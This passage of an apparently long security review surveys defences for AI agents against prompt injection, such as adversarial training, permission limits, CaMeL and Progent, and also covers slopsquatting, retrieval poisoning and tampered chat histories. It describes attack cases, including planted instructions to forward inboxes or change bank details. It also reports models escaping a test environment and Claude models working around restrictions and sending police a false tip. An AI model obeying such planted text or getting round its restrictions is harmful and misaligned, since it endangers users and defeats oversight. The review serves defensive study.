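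GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained with the Instruction Hierarchy, maintained its performance on ordinary tasks but did not resist the handwritten attack. Under that attack, it scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks, about the same as its 0.71 and 0.73 on ordinary ones.

Later methods do better. He and colleagues tested several on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using attack programs that could revise an injection about 250 times. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger program succeeded on 70% of the tasks when the model had no defence, 30% after SecOPD training and 5% after training with their own method, PIPETTE. After PIPETTE training, the model completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 93.8%. But the attack programs used small models and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so this was a milder test than the one in which Nasr and colleagues defeated MetaSecAlign, SecAlign's successor.

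### When more training attacks don't help

Most developers collect training examples by running an automated attacker against their own model and keeping the attacks that succeed. He et al. tested whether a better attacker produces a better-defended model, using two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and supplied 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and supplied 4,282.

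The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of cases and the other copy in 27.5%. The larger collection also gave weaker protection in two of the three other comparisons, which used a different training method, a different model or both.

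The sample is small. The percentages correspond to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and all 40 were chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). In the other three comparisons, the two copies differed by one or two tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a larger collection need not help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

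He and colleagues think that repetition explains the result. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it gets rewarded for using the trick again. Both programs also get rewarded for variety in wording, but RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE instead sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding a new technique. Its collection gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four comparisons, but it was also the largest, so variety may not be the only reason.

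Training can also fail by making the agent give up whenever a document contains anything that resembles a command. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and 15.5% after learning to copy correct actions from RL-Hammer's examples. PIPETTE avoids this by training the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and by rewarding it for finishing the task as well as for ignoring the injection.

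### The case for using them anyway

Defenders accept that these measures can't guarantee safety. Narisetty and colleagues, who favour controls outside the model, still see value in filters and training as "one layer of defense-in-depth". David C advises operators to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who understand how their products reduce the risk.

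Reducing the number of successful attacks has some value, because most attackers don't tailor their attacks to one system. In the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, 99% of injections were direct instructions to the model to abandon its task. StruQ and SecAlign were most effective against a similar handwritten attack. Gavish reports that training has also made Gemini better at ignoring planted instructions without making it less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures.

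An attacker also needs more attempts when the success rate is lower. If attempts are independent, the average is two when each has a 50% chance of success and about 33 when each has a 3% chance. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who has to refine an attack is likely to leave traces.

As with verifiers, a second layer adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first, and Liu's results show that different detectors can miss the same kind of attack. No detector caught more than 39% of the BIPIA injections that asked for a harmless but unrelated task, except PIGuard, which had trained on that benchmark. Liu therefore recommends combining detectors with controls on the system around the model.

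## How much does limiting the system's permissions help?

Attack detectors and special training are meant to keep planted instructions from influencing the model. An operator can also assume that some will get through, and limit what the model can do afterwards. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule came out of a discussion on X between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

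Suppose an assistant can summarise a user's e-mail and also send messages. Strangers can write to the user but may not send mail from the user's account. Under the rule, the assistant can't send mail either once its input includes a stranger's message, though it can still show the user a summary. An instruction in the message to forward the whole inbox therefore fails, however persuasive the wording.

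Meta has a similar rule of thumb, the Rule of Two, which allows an agent at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the power to make changes or send information out. The e-mail assistant has all three until the operator removes its ability to send. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies the rule to groups of agents.

### Whose permission counts

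Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a formal rule that is close to David C's. Let X be the set of people whose text has influenced the agent so far, and let P(u, a) mean that person u may perform action a. The agent may then perform only the actions in

Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) for every u in X}

Each new author whose text the agent reads can shrink the set of actions the agent may take, but never enlarge it. If the user may send mail and edit a shared calendar, and a colleague may only edit the calendar, an agent that has read the colleague's document may edit the calendar but not send mail.

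The order in which the agent reads and sends therefore matters. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report and then go through the new mail. The agent can do both if it sends the report first, but if it opens a stranger's message before that, the rule blocks the report.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that an agent under this rule never exceeds the permissions of anyone who influenced it, as long as the software records every influence correctly. They have not tested the rule on agents that take real actions, and they make no claim about how many tasks such an agent could still finish. The rule blocks some tasks that users want done, such as having the e-mail assistant read a stranger's question and then send a reply. Other designs try to allow some of these tasks without giving the stranger control.

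### Checking each tool call

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its task needs. In its simplest form, the operator decides which tools the agent can call. Alhindi tested this with seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose access controls come with mathematical proofs. The prototype ran in an emulator, in a configuration that the proofs don't cover. The kernel matters because a flaw in the software that enforces a limit can let the agent get around it. In July 2026, according to Alhindi, OpenAI models got out of a test environment through a flaw in its only outside connection.

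Alhindi ran 249 attacked cases from the AgentDojo benchmark three times each, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function and 7% of the time when it could call only those its task needed. Without an attack, the agent completed 68% of tasks with every function available and 58% under the limits, but there were only 37 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. Alhindi based the permissions on the benchmark's solution to each task. An operator who has to guess them in advance would probably grant more.

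In a harsher test, a script replaced the model and made every call the attack required, as if the attacker had full control of the agent. The kernel blocked 181 of 248 attacks, or 73%. The other 67 used only functions that the user's task also needed. Better-worded injections would not change these figures, because they don't depend on how susceptible a model is to injection, but an attacker could lower the block rate by choosing goals that fall within the permissions. In the main test, about half of the attacks that got past the limits did this by using the payment function, which the agent needed to pay the user's bill, to pay a different recipient.

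Checking a tool call's details as well as the tool's name can stop some of these. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. The rules can specify who may receive a message or how many e-mails the agent may read. If no rule allows a call, Progent blocks it. Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them and updates them as the agent works.

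Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice:

1. From the request alone, the rule-writing model allows only a search for Alice's e-mail with that subject line.
2. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes three more permissions: reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack.
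3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that name.
4. One of the recent e-mails tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows sending e-mail, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The rule-writing model also reads untrusted text in steps 2 to 4, so an attacker could trick it into proposing a harmful permission. Progent therefore compares each proposal with the current rules, using a program that checks logical formulas. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

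A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that they allow nothing new. The narrowing in step 3 meets this condition. The extra permissions in step 2 do not, so they need approval from the user or from a setting the user has chosen.

### Following the data

Progent's rules don't depend on where a recipient's address came from. Other designs attach labels to data and carry them along as the agent works. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret.

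When the software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter of their trust labels and the stricter of their secrecy labels. A summary based on a stranger's e-mail and a private contract is therefore both untrusted and secret. The operator can forbid payments to any recipient taken from untrusted data, and forbid sending secret data outside the company. Ordinary software enforces both rules, regardless of the model's output.

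Once an agent has read one untrusted e-mail, the "untrusted" label spreads to everything it writes afterwards, and the agent can do very little. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which reduces this problem by hiding some data from the model that plans the work. The planner can refer to "message 1" and pass it to a tool without reading it. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely, with a modest loss of usefulness.

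### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich published in 2025, also uses labels, but it fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise Alice's latest e-mail about the budget and send the summary to Bob. Alice's e-mail quotes a stranger's message, which contains a planted instruction to send the user's inbox to another address.

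1. A planning model receives the request and the list of tools, but no e-mail. It writes a short program that finds Alice's message, has it summarised, looks up Bob's address and sends him the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the message and records where it came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and writes the summary. The planted instruction may distort the summary, but it can't add a line to the program.
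4. The interpreter finds Bob's address in the user's contacts and records that source too.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the operator's policy. The recipient is acceptable because the address came from the contacts. If Bob isn't allowed to read Alice's message, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

The inbox never leaves the account, because the program has no step that sends it. If the user had instead asked for the summary to go to whatever address Alice gives in her message, the program would still be fixed, but the recipient would come from untrusted text. A policy that blocks such recipients would stop the stranger from redirecting the summary, but it would also stop Alice from giving a legitimate new address.

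A 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes design patterns for agents in different situations. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent chooses its actions before reading outside content. Other designs keep that content away from the model that acts, or from every model when none needs to read it.

Alhindi built an example of this last approach, a team of five agents that pays a company's suppliers. Only one agent could read e-mail, and it had no other tools. Each agent obeyed the Rule of Two, but they passed text to one another. Alhindi sent a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. In 23 of 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent, which changed the details in seven of those runs. Alhindi then replaced the e-mail agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier.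 In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent.

Checking each agent separately would have missed this problem, because the danger came from the connections between them. The break-in at Cline had a similar cause. The job that read problem reports shared storage with the job that published releases.

### Asking a person

Most of these designs prompt the user when a rule can't settle whether an action is acceptable. In tests of Progent on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposed expansion of permissions. Only 6% of rule updates involved such an expansion, so the reviewer had little to approve.

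That result shows what a careful reviewer can catch in a benchmark, but it provides little evidence about a busy customer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, but neither they nor Shi and colleagues measure it. The warning is still worth taking seriously. If a user receives ten requests a day and one in 5,000 is malicious, the first malicious one will arrive after about 500 days on average. Lawyers have signed briefs with invented cases even though they had a professional duty to check them and far fewer documents to approve.

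The software should display the recipient and content from the actual tool call in the request, rather than rely on the agent's description of the action. An attacker who controls the agent can influence that description, so it could read "Send the summary to Bob" when the recipient's address belongs to someone else.

### Results on the benchmarks

CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence, according to its developers' figures, which Narisetty and colleagues cite. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Its models process 2.82 times as much input text and produce 2.73 times as much output.

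Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with no significant loss of usefulness. To represent a careless user, they approved every request for new permissions in the test that produced the 1.0% figure. The guarantee against unapproved expansion of permissions therefore had no effect, and the result depended on the rule-writing model not proposing harmful permissions. Attack success was slightly higher, at 2.5%, when the initial rules stayed fixed, presumably because the updates also narrow the rules.

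Progent also helped models that were already hard to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, and with a version of SecAlign it fell from 4.8% to 0.3%.

Narisetty and colleagues, who build agent-security tools, ran their own test of Progent in June 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but that average includes a set of office tasks on which no attack worked even without a defence. On the other two sets, banking and Slack, the average fell from 38.7% to 6.4%. Their adaptive attack did no better than the static one, possibly because its wording was too mild. It disguised the malicious action as a routine step to fool the model that writes the rules, and this probably also made the agent less likely to carry out the action.

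Progent also had much greater drawbacks in this rerun. Under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and using Progent took about 15 times as many model calls per task. The small model also wrote the rules, whereas Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4o to write them. Poorly written rules could explain much of the drop in completed tasks.

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, testing CaMeL and Progent on four benchmarks. They used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the others. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

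| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 86.0% | 0.2% / 42.5% | 7.1% / 80.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 77.8% | 19.0% / 44.8% | 0.7% / 81.0% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 68.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 2.2% / 6.7% |
| DTap | 38.7% / 80.7% | 28.4% / 68.7% | 31.1% / 77.1% |

On AgentDojo, both designs stop most attacks, though CaMeL completes far fewer tasks than its developers reported with another model. AgentDyn uses open-ended tasks that require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds. Attacks almost never succeed there, but the agents also complete hardly any tasks, which an operator who measured only attack success would miss.

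On DTap, the agents stay useful but the protection is weak. DTap covers 14 fields of work, and an automated attacker wrote its injections. The weak protection may be partly because some attacks arrive in the descriptions of the agent's tools rather than in e-mails or web pages. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions, the attack success rate against their own system, RATION, fell from 6.4% to zero in DTap's telecoms tasks. CaMeL's planner and Progent's rule-writing model also read tool descriptions and treat them as trusted.

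Du and colleagues developed RATION as a rival to these systems, and it performed best in their comparison, so other groups should repeat the test. Their adaptive attacks also targeted RATION rather than CaMeL or Progent. When they replayed the strongest attack in the telecoms tasks, it succeeded 47.0% of the time against CaMeL and 51.2% against Progent, compared with 64.5% with no defence. Nobody has yet tested these designs as hard as Nasr and colleagues tested the twelve filters and training methods.

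### Controls on a command line

The least favourable evidence comes from a benchmark introduced in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026). Its agents work through a computer's command line, where they can edit files, install software or contact websites. The researchers adapted Progent and CaMeL to this setting and tested five models on up to 200 combinations of task and attack. The table gives the attack success rates.

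| Model | No control | CaMeL-style control | Adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither control clearly reduced attack success on any model, and the adapted Progent clearly increased it on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The adapted Progent also cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 54.0% to 17.0%. Meta-SecAlign reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% in its smaller version and from 29.6% to 7.8% in its larger one.

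Nguyen and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to their own adaptations. Progent's rules work well when each tool does one thing and has a field for the recipient. A single typed command can combine several actions, so the researchers had to break it into parts before they could apply any rules. Their CaMeL-style control kept the idea of basing the policy only on the user's request, but it left out the interpreter and the second model, so the model that chose the commands still read the untrusted text.

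The scoring may also hide some of the benefit. Another language model read each record and counted an agent as compromised if it adopted the attacker's goal, whether or not it achieved anything. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the agent was blocked when it tried to steal a key. Training a model to ignore the attacker's instructions lowers this score directly, while a permission control is meant to work after the model has been fooled. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also hard to interpret because a spending limit cut short many of its runs in the main benchmark.

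Meta-SecAlign's success is also limited, because INFUSE uses fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks had beaten the same defence 96% of the time. Permission controls don't seem to transfer easily to an agent with a general-purpose command line, so an operator who wants their protection may have to give the agent narrower tools. Nguyen and colleagues found some indirect support for this when they replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents with separate tools for different actions. Only 22% of the attacks worked again.

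### What still gets through

None of these designs protects the text the user reads. In the CaMeL example, the stranger's message could put a false claim in the summary, that Alice had approved a budget she had rejected. Bob would receive this summary through a permitted action, from the right sender. Shi and colleagues and CaMeL's developers all say their systems are not meant to stop such attacks. The fake login page in the legal assistant Vincent also reached its victim through an ordinary answer, without any forbidden tool call.

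The labels can be wrong from the start. Nearly all these systems trust what the user enters, but a user may paste in a paragraph from a malicious website. Someone may copy an attacker's text into a new document, which the software records as that person's own work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof assumes that this never happens. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

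Attackers can also misuse actions that the task requires. A shopping agent may have permission to buy any of ten products, and a seller can plant text that makes it prefer one. Du and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to restart a service. A planted log entry could make the agent restart it repeatedly until nobody can use the service. Each restart is permitted, so a rule that checks one call at a time won't stop them. RATION therefore also counts actions over the whole task and interrupts the agent when it exceeds the usual number.

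Information can also leak indirectly. CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker could learn something about private data without receiving it, by causing an error that occurs only when the data has a certain value and then observing whether the program continues.

The hardest tasks for these designs are those in which the agent can't know what to do until it has read the untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar." CaMeL's planner can write that condition into its program in advance. But if the user asks it to carry out the to-do list in Alice's e-mail, it can't write the steps in advance because they depend on what the list says. The software then has to refuse, ask the user about each new action, or let the e-mail determine what happens next.

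## Which failures are hard to assign to one category?

Some failures are hard to classify as either a mistake or an attack. An attacker can exploit a mistake that a model makes on its own, or plant a falsehood that later looks like an ordinary error. Other incidents look like break-ins but involve no attacker. An operator who knows which kind of failure occurred can choose controls to match.

### Software that doesn't exist

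Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command installs a package by name, and installing it can run its code. Anyone with an e-mail address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews a first upload.

Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, of the security firm Aikido, traced one such name, react-codeshift, to instruction files that a model wrote for AI agents in October 2025. The name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the files, and by January 2026 a command to download and run react-codeshift appeared in 237 code repositories. Eriksen then registered the name with an empty package so that no attacker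 could. After the first day's automated scans, downloads continued at one to four a day. Eriksen attributes them to agents following the instructions, though a download count can't confirm that.

When a model recommends a package name it made up, that is a reliability failure as long as the name remains unregistered. It is usually a minor one, because the install command just returns an error. If an attacker registers the name with malicious code, the same recommendation leads to a security failure. The command now works, so the developer sees no error, and the property lost is the integrity of the developer's computer rather than the truth of the recommendation. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

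### Why repeated errors are the exploitable ones

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands and by asking each model which packages its code or the task required. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

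They then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name reappeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared.

An attacker can exploit a made-up package name only if the model repeats it. Suppose that 10,000 developers ask a model for help with similar tasks, and that 500 of the answers name a package that doesn't exist. If all 500 names are different and never recur, nobody will install a package that an attacker registers after seeing its name. If 200 of the answers contain the same name, the error rate is still 5%, but up to 200 developers could install the attacker's package.

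Repetition also defeats detection methods that compare several answers, because an invented name that appears in ten out of ten answers looks like a learned fact. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers can monitor popular models to collect frequently invented names, then register them in advance. It proposes a control that works while the model is generating text.

### How often it happens now

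Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models mentioned did not exist. This is close to the rate for commercial models in 2024, though the two studies extracted names differently. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, which was higher than those of the two Claude models but far below the 2024 average for open models.

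An earlier version of Churilov's study reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. That version checked package names against outdated lists and counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package's name in the registry can differ from its name in code. Checking every name against the live registries in November 2026 lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study but about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering a few of them. However, four of the 104 belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can use, and PyPI's naming rules left only 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list open to registration.

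Attackers have used few of these names so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%). One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22. At least 23 other names the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names in April 2026, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. Only one of the 104 names was registered afterwards, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The comparison is too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%.

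Models also invent web addresses. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, tested two small commercial models with 685,339 questions about 913 brands. The answers contained 2.1 million addresses, of which 13,229 were confirmed as malicious. About 250,000 invented domains were still available to register. In several cases, attackers registered a domain 18 to 51 days after the researchers flagged it. This doesn't prove that the attackers got the idea from a model, because a person could also guess a plausible address for a bank. The danger to the user is the same either way, and filters that rely on a site's reputation have no information about a new domain.

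### Controls for invented names

Looking up a package name in the registry can show that the model invented it, but only until an attacker registers that name. After that, the lookup finds a real package. A court database is less vulnerable to this because strangers can't add judgments to it.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) followed the lookup with a classifier that examines ten features of a package's name and registry record. Half of the names their system flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a lookup alone would have accepted them.

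Other controls make the model less likely to invent a name in the first place. Spracklen and colleagues tested three on two small open models, with these shares of invented names:

| Control | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieving descriptions of real packages | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Asking the model to check its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training on valid answers | 2.7% | 10.3% |

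Further training worked best, but it cut DeepSeek's score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which tends to classify almost any package name as valid.

The best control can change when someone is trying to cause the error. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small open models in four programming languages. With ordinary prompts, retrieval reduced invented package names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. Always choosing the most probable token gave the best balance, on average, between avoiding invented names and making useful recommendations. They then put made-up package names into the prompts, which raised the share of invented names by up to 45 percentage points. With these prompts, retrieval and self-checking did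 better than every method that only changed how the model picks tokens.

A list of approved packages protects against both the error and the attack if the software refuses to install anything else. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and note that someone has to keep them up to date. Asking the user to approve each installation is easier to set up, but Eriksen expects most people to simply press "y".

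### A false statement in a real source

Suppose a shop's support assistant uses the company's internal wiki to answer questions, and the wiki lists a 30-day return period. Someone with access to the wiki adds a page that lists 90 days. The assistant retrieves the new page, tells a customer "90 days" and cites the page. A groundedness check accepts the answer because it matches the page.

This is a security failure because the cause was deliberate, but it isn't a prompt injection, because the page contains no instruction to obey. The answer is false, as a fabrication would be, but the page supports it. If an employee had typed "90" by accident, the model's input and output would have been identical, but this would be a reliability failure. Chen and colleagues treat corrupted and biased document collections as a single risk to retrieval systems, which makes sense here because nothing in the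 text distinguishes the two.

Zou and colleagues demonstrated this attack, which they called PoisonedRAG, in 2024 and found that a handful of planted texts can be enough for it to succeed. Controls against prompt injection do little to stop it because they target instructions. The attack instead puts false information in the wiki, which the assistant is supposed to use to answer questions about returns.

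Controls that stop a model from accepting a false claim phrased as an order may not work when the claim is stated as fact. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (November 2026), Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a false claim in both forms. When the text ordered the model to accept the claim, two controls that separate or refuse such orders reduced acceptance to zero. When the text stated the claim as an accepted fact, the model accepted it in 48.6% of its turns with no defence, and in 49.5% and 47.7% with the two controls. The second test used only 20 conversations per condition, but its results give no sign that the controls helped.

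### Vetting and comparing sources

Checking where a passage came from can work better than inspecting its text. Giovanny and colleagues required every retrieved passage to carry a record of its address, its role and the time it was fetched, and compared that record with a list of expected sources. They tested this on ten scenarios built from PoisonedRAG's planted passages. The model accepted the false claim in seven scenarios without a defence and in none with the full set of checks.

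With only ten scenarios, the true acceptance rate under the defence could still be as high as 28%. The planted passages also arrived without a source record, which made them easy to flag. The result shows a system can keep out documents from unknown sources. It doesn't cover the wiki example, where the false page comes from a source on the list. Giovanny and colleagues say their check can't detect a false claim from a compromised source.

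Another option is to compare several sources before answering. If an assistant retrieves five passages and follows the majority, however, an attacker who has planted three of them wins. The attacker can also split a false claim into pieces that look harmless separately and seem to confirm one another. Giovanny and colleagues tested such claims on the same Gemini model, and acceptance rose with the number of pieces:

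| Pieces | Share of turns in which the model accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19.5% |
| 6 | 30.0% |
| 10 | 34.1% |

None of their checks flagged any of the pieces. Comparing sources therefore helps only if the attacker can't write to all of them. The shop's assistant could compare the wiki with the published terms of sale, which only the legal department can edit. That comparison would also catch the employee's typing error.

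### Changing what the assistant said earlier

The software around a language model stores the conversation and sends it back to the model with each new message, because the model itself retains nothing of the conversation between turns. Anyone who can write to that store can insert text into the assistant's earlier answers, and the model will treat that text as its own.

In a study cited by Giovanny and colleagues, Kaya and others examined 17 chatbot plug-ins that serve more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plug-ins sent conversation histories without checking them for changes, and forging a history made prompt injections three to eight times as successful.

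Software can detect such changes with a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a digest. The software computes the digest of the history h at the end of each turn, and at the next turn accepts the loaded history h′ only if

H(h′) = H(h)

Changing one character of the history almost certainly changes its digest. In the tests, comparing digests caught all 126 alterations on each of two models and raised no false alarms in 600 unaltered conversations. It caught none in 20 further conversations where the attacker could also replace the stored digest. Such an attacker can recompute the digest after altering the history, as Eve recomputes the checksum after altering Alice's message, so the operator has to store the digest where the attacker can't write or protect it with a secret key.

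Perfect detection made little difference to how often the models accepted the false claims in these tests, because they rarely accepted them even without the check. Without it, Gemini and another model, GLM-4.5-Air, accepted the false claim in 0.1% to 5.6% of turns, depending on the type of alteration to the history. For one type, GLM's rate was 2.5% without the check and 2.7% with it. With the check on, the rate was still 2.2% when the next question left the claim out, so Giovanny and colleagues regard a few percent as GLM's base rate.

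The check was more useful on a separate benchmark of poisoned agent memory, where it cut acceptance from 27 of 35 cases to 13. It flagged 21 cases but could not detect the other 14, which involved no change to stored data.

Giovanny and colleagues sum up the main limit as "integrity is not truth". If an assistant invents a court case in its second answer, the digest protects that answer from tampering, so the invented case stays in the conversation as the model wrote it.

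### Harm with nobody attacking

An agent can also do damage that looks like the work of an intruder. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, during tests and internal use. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

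These are reliability failures when classified by cause, because no adversary planted an instruction or wanted the outcome. Microsoft's taxonomy would classify many of them as security failures, because it includes excessive agency and incorrect permissions in that category whether or not anyone exploits them. The symptoms also suggest an attack. A website's owner who sees in the log that a visitor filed a false report or got around a restriction can't tell from the log whether an attacker was steering the agent.

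Limiting permissions helps because the limit applies whatever the reason for the agent's action. Let P be the set of actions that the agent is able to take, r(a) the rate at which it takes action a when it shouldn't, and c(a) the average cost of doing so. Then

expected harm = Σ r(a) · c(a), summed over every action a in P

An attacker can greatly increase r(a), while an ordinary mistake may happen only occasionally. In both cases, removing an action from P removes its whole contribution to the sum. Anthropic responded this way by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

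Limiting the harm an action can do also helps. Suppose an agent tidies folders 1,000 times a week and deletes the wrong one once in every 2,000 attempts, or about once every two weeks. If the software lets it move folders to a recycle bin but not empty the bin, it will make mistakes at the same rate, but people can restore the folders.

Some permission designs work less well against mistakes because they restrict the agent only after it has read text from a stranger, and the agent may make a mistake before reading any.

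| Control | Planted instruction | The agent's own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tools the task needs | Blocks actions outside the task | Blocks actions outside the task |
| Permissions fall to those of each author the agent has read | Blocks what the attacker may not do | No effect if the agent has read only the user's text |
| Labels that mark data as untrusted | Block risky uses of the attacker's data | No effect if all the data is trusted |
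| Labels that mark data as secret | Block forbidden disclosures | Block forbidden disclosures |
| Plan fixed before reading | Stops added steps | The plan itself may be wrong |

These entries are based on how the designs work and don't measure how much each design reduces mistakes. Alhindi's limits blocked 73% of scripted attacks, but that figure depends on the attackers' goals in the benchmark. Accidental actions could fall within the permissions more or less often than those attacks did. For example, an agent that has to delete old files needs permission to delete, and it can still delete the wrong ones.

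The customer-service model's leak of its price list is easier to prevent than to classify. The customer may have planted an instruction, or the model may have misread an innocent message. In either case, software that labels the list as secret and blocks secret data from leaving the company would stop the e-mail.

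## How should an operator choose and test controls for a given system?

Suppose that a law firm uses a research assistant that searches court decisions, reads files sent by outsiders and can e-mail clients. Its controls have to deal with at least five failures:

1. The assistant cites a case that no court ever decided.
2. It cites a real case but misdescribes the ruling.
3. A file from the other side contains a hidden instruction to e-mail the firm's notes to an outside address, and the assistant obeys.
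4. The other side sends a forged delivery note dated 3 March. The goods arrived on 20 March, but the assistant reports 3 March and cites the note.
5. The assistant e-mails one client's advice to another client with a similar name.

The hidden instruction and the forged note are security failures, and the other three are reliability failures.

### Matching controls to failures

The entries in this table are judgments based on how the controls work and on tests of similar controls in other systems. A firm should check these judgments on its own assistant.

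| Control | Invented case | Real case misdescribed | Hidden instruction | Forged note | Misaddressed e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record lookup | Catches most | No effect | No effect | Helps only if an independent record exists | No effect |
| Claim verification | Catches most | Catches many | May catch a false answer, but not an action | Accepts the false date | No effect |
| Abstention | Fewer errors, but fewer right answers | Prevents some | No effect | No effect | Helps if the assistant asks which client is meant |
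| Sanitisation | No effect | No effect | Removes invisible text only | No effect | No effect |
| Attack detection | No effect | No effect | Catches some | No instruction to detect | No effect |
| Permission limits | No effect | No effect | Block forbidden actions | No effect | Block some recipients |
| Human approval | Works if the reviewer looks up the case | Works if the reviewer reads the case | Works if the screen shows the real recipient and text | Works if the reviewer checks the note's origin | Works if the reviewer checks the recipient |

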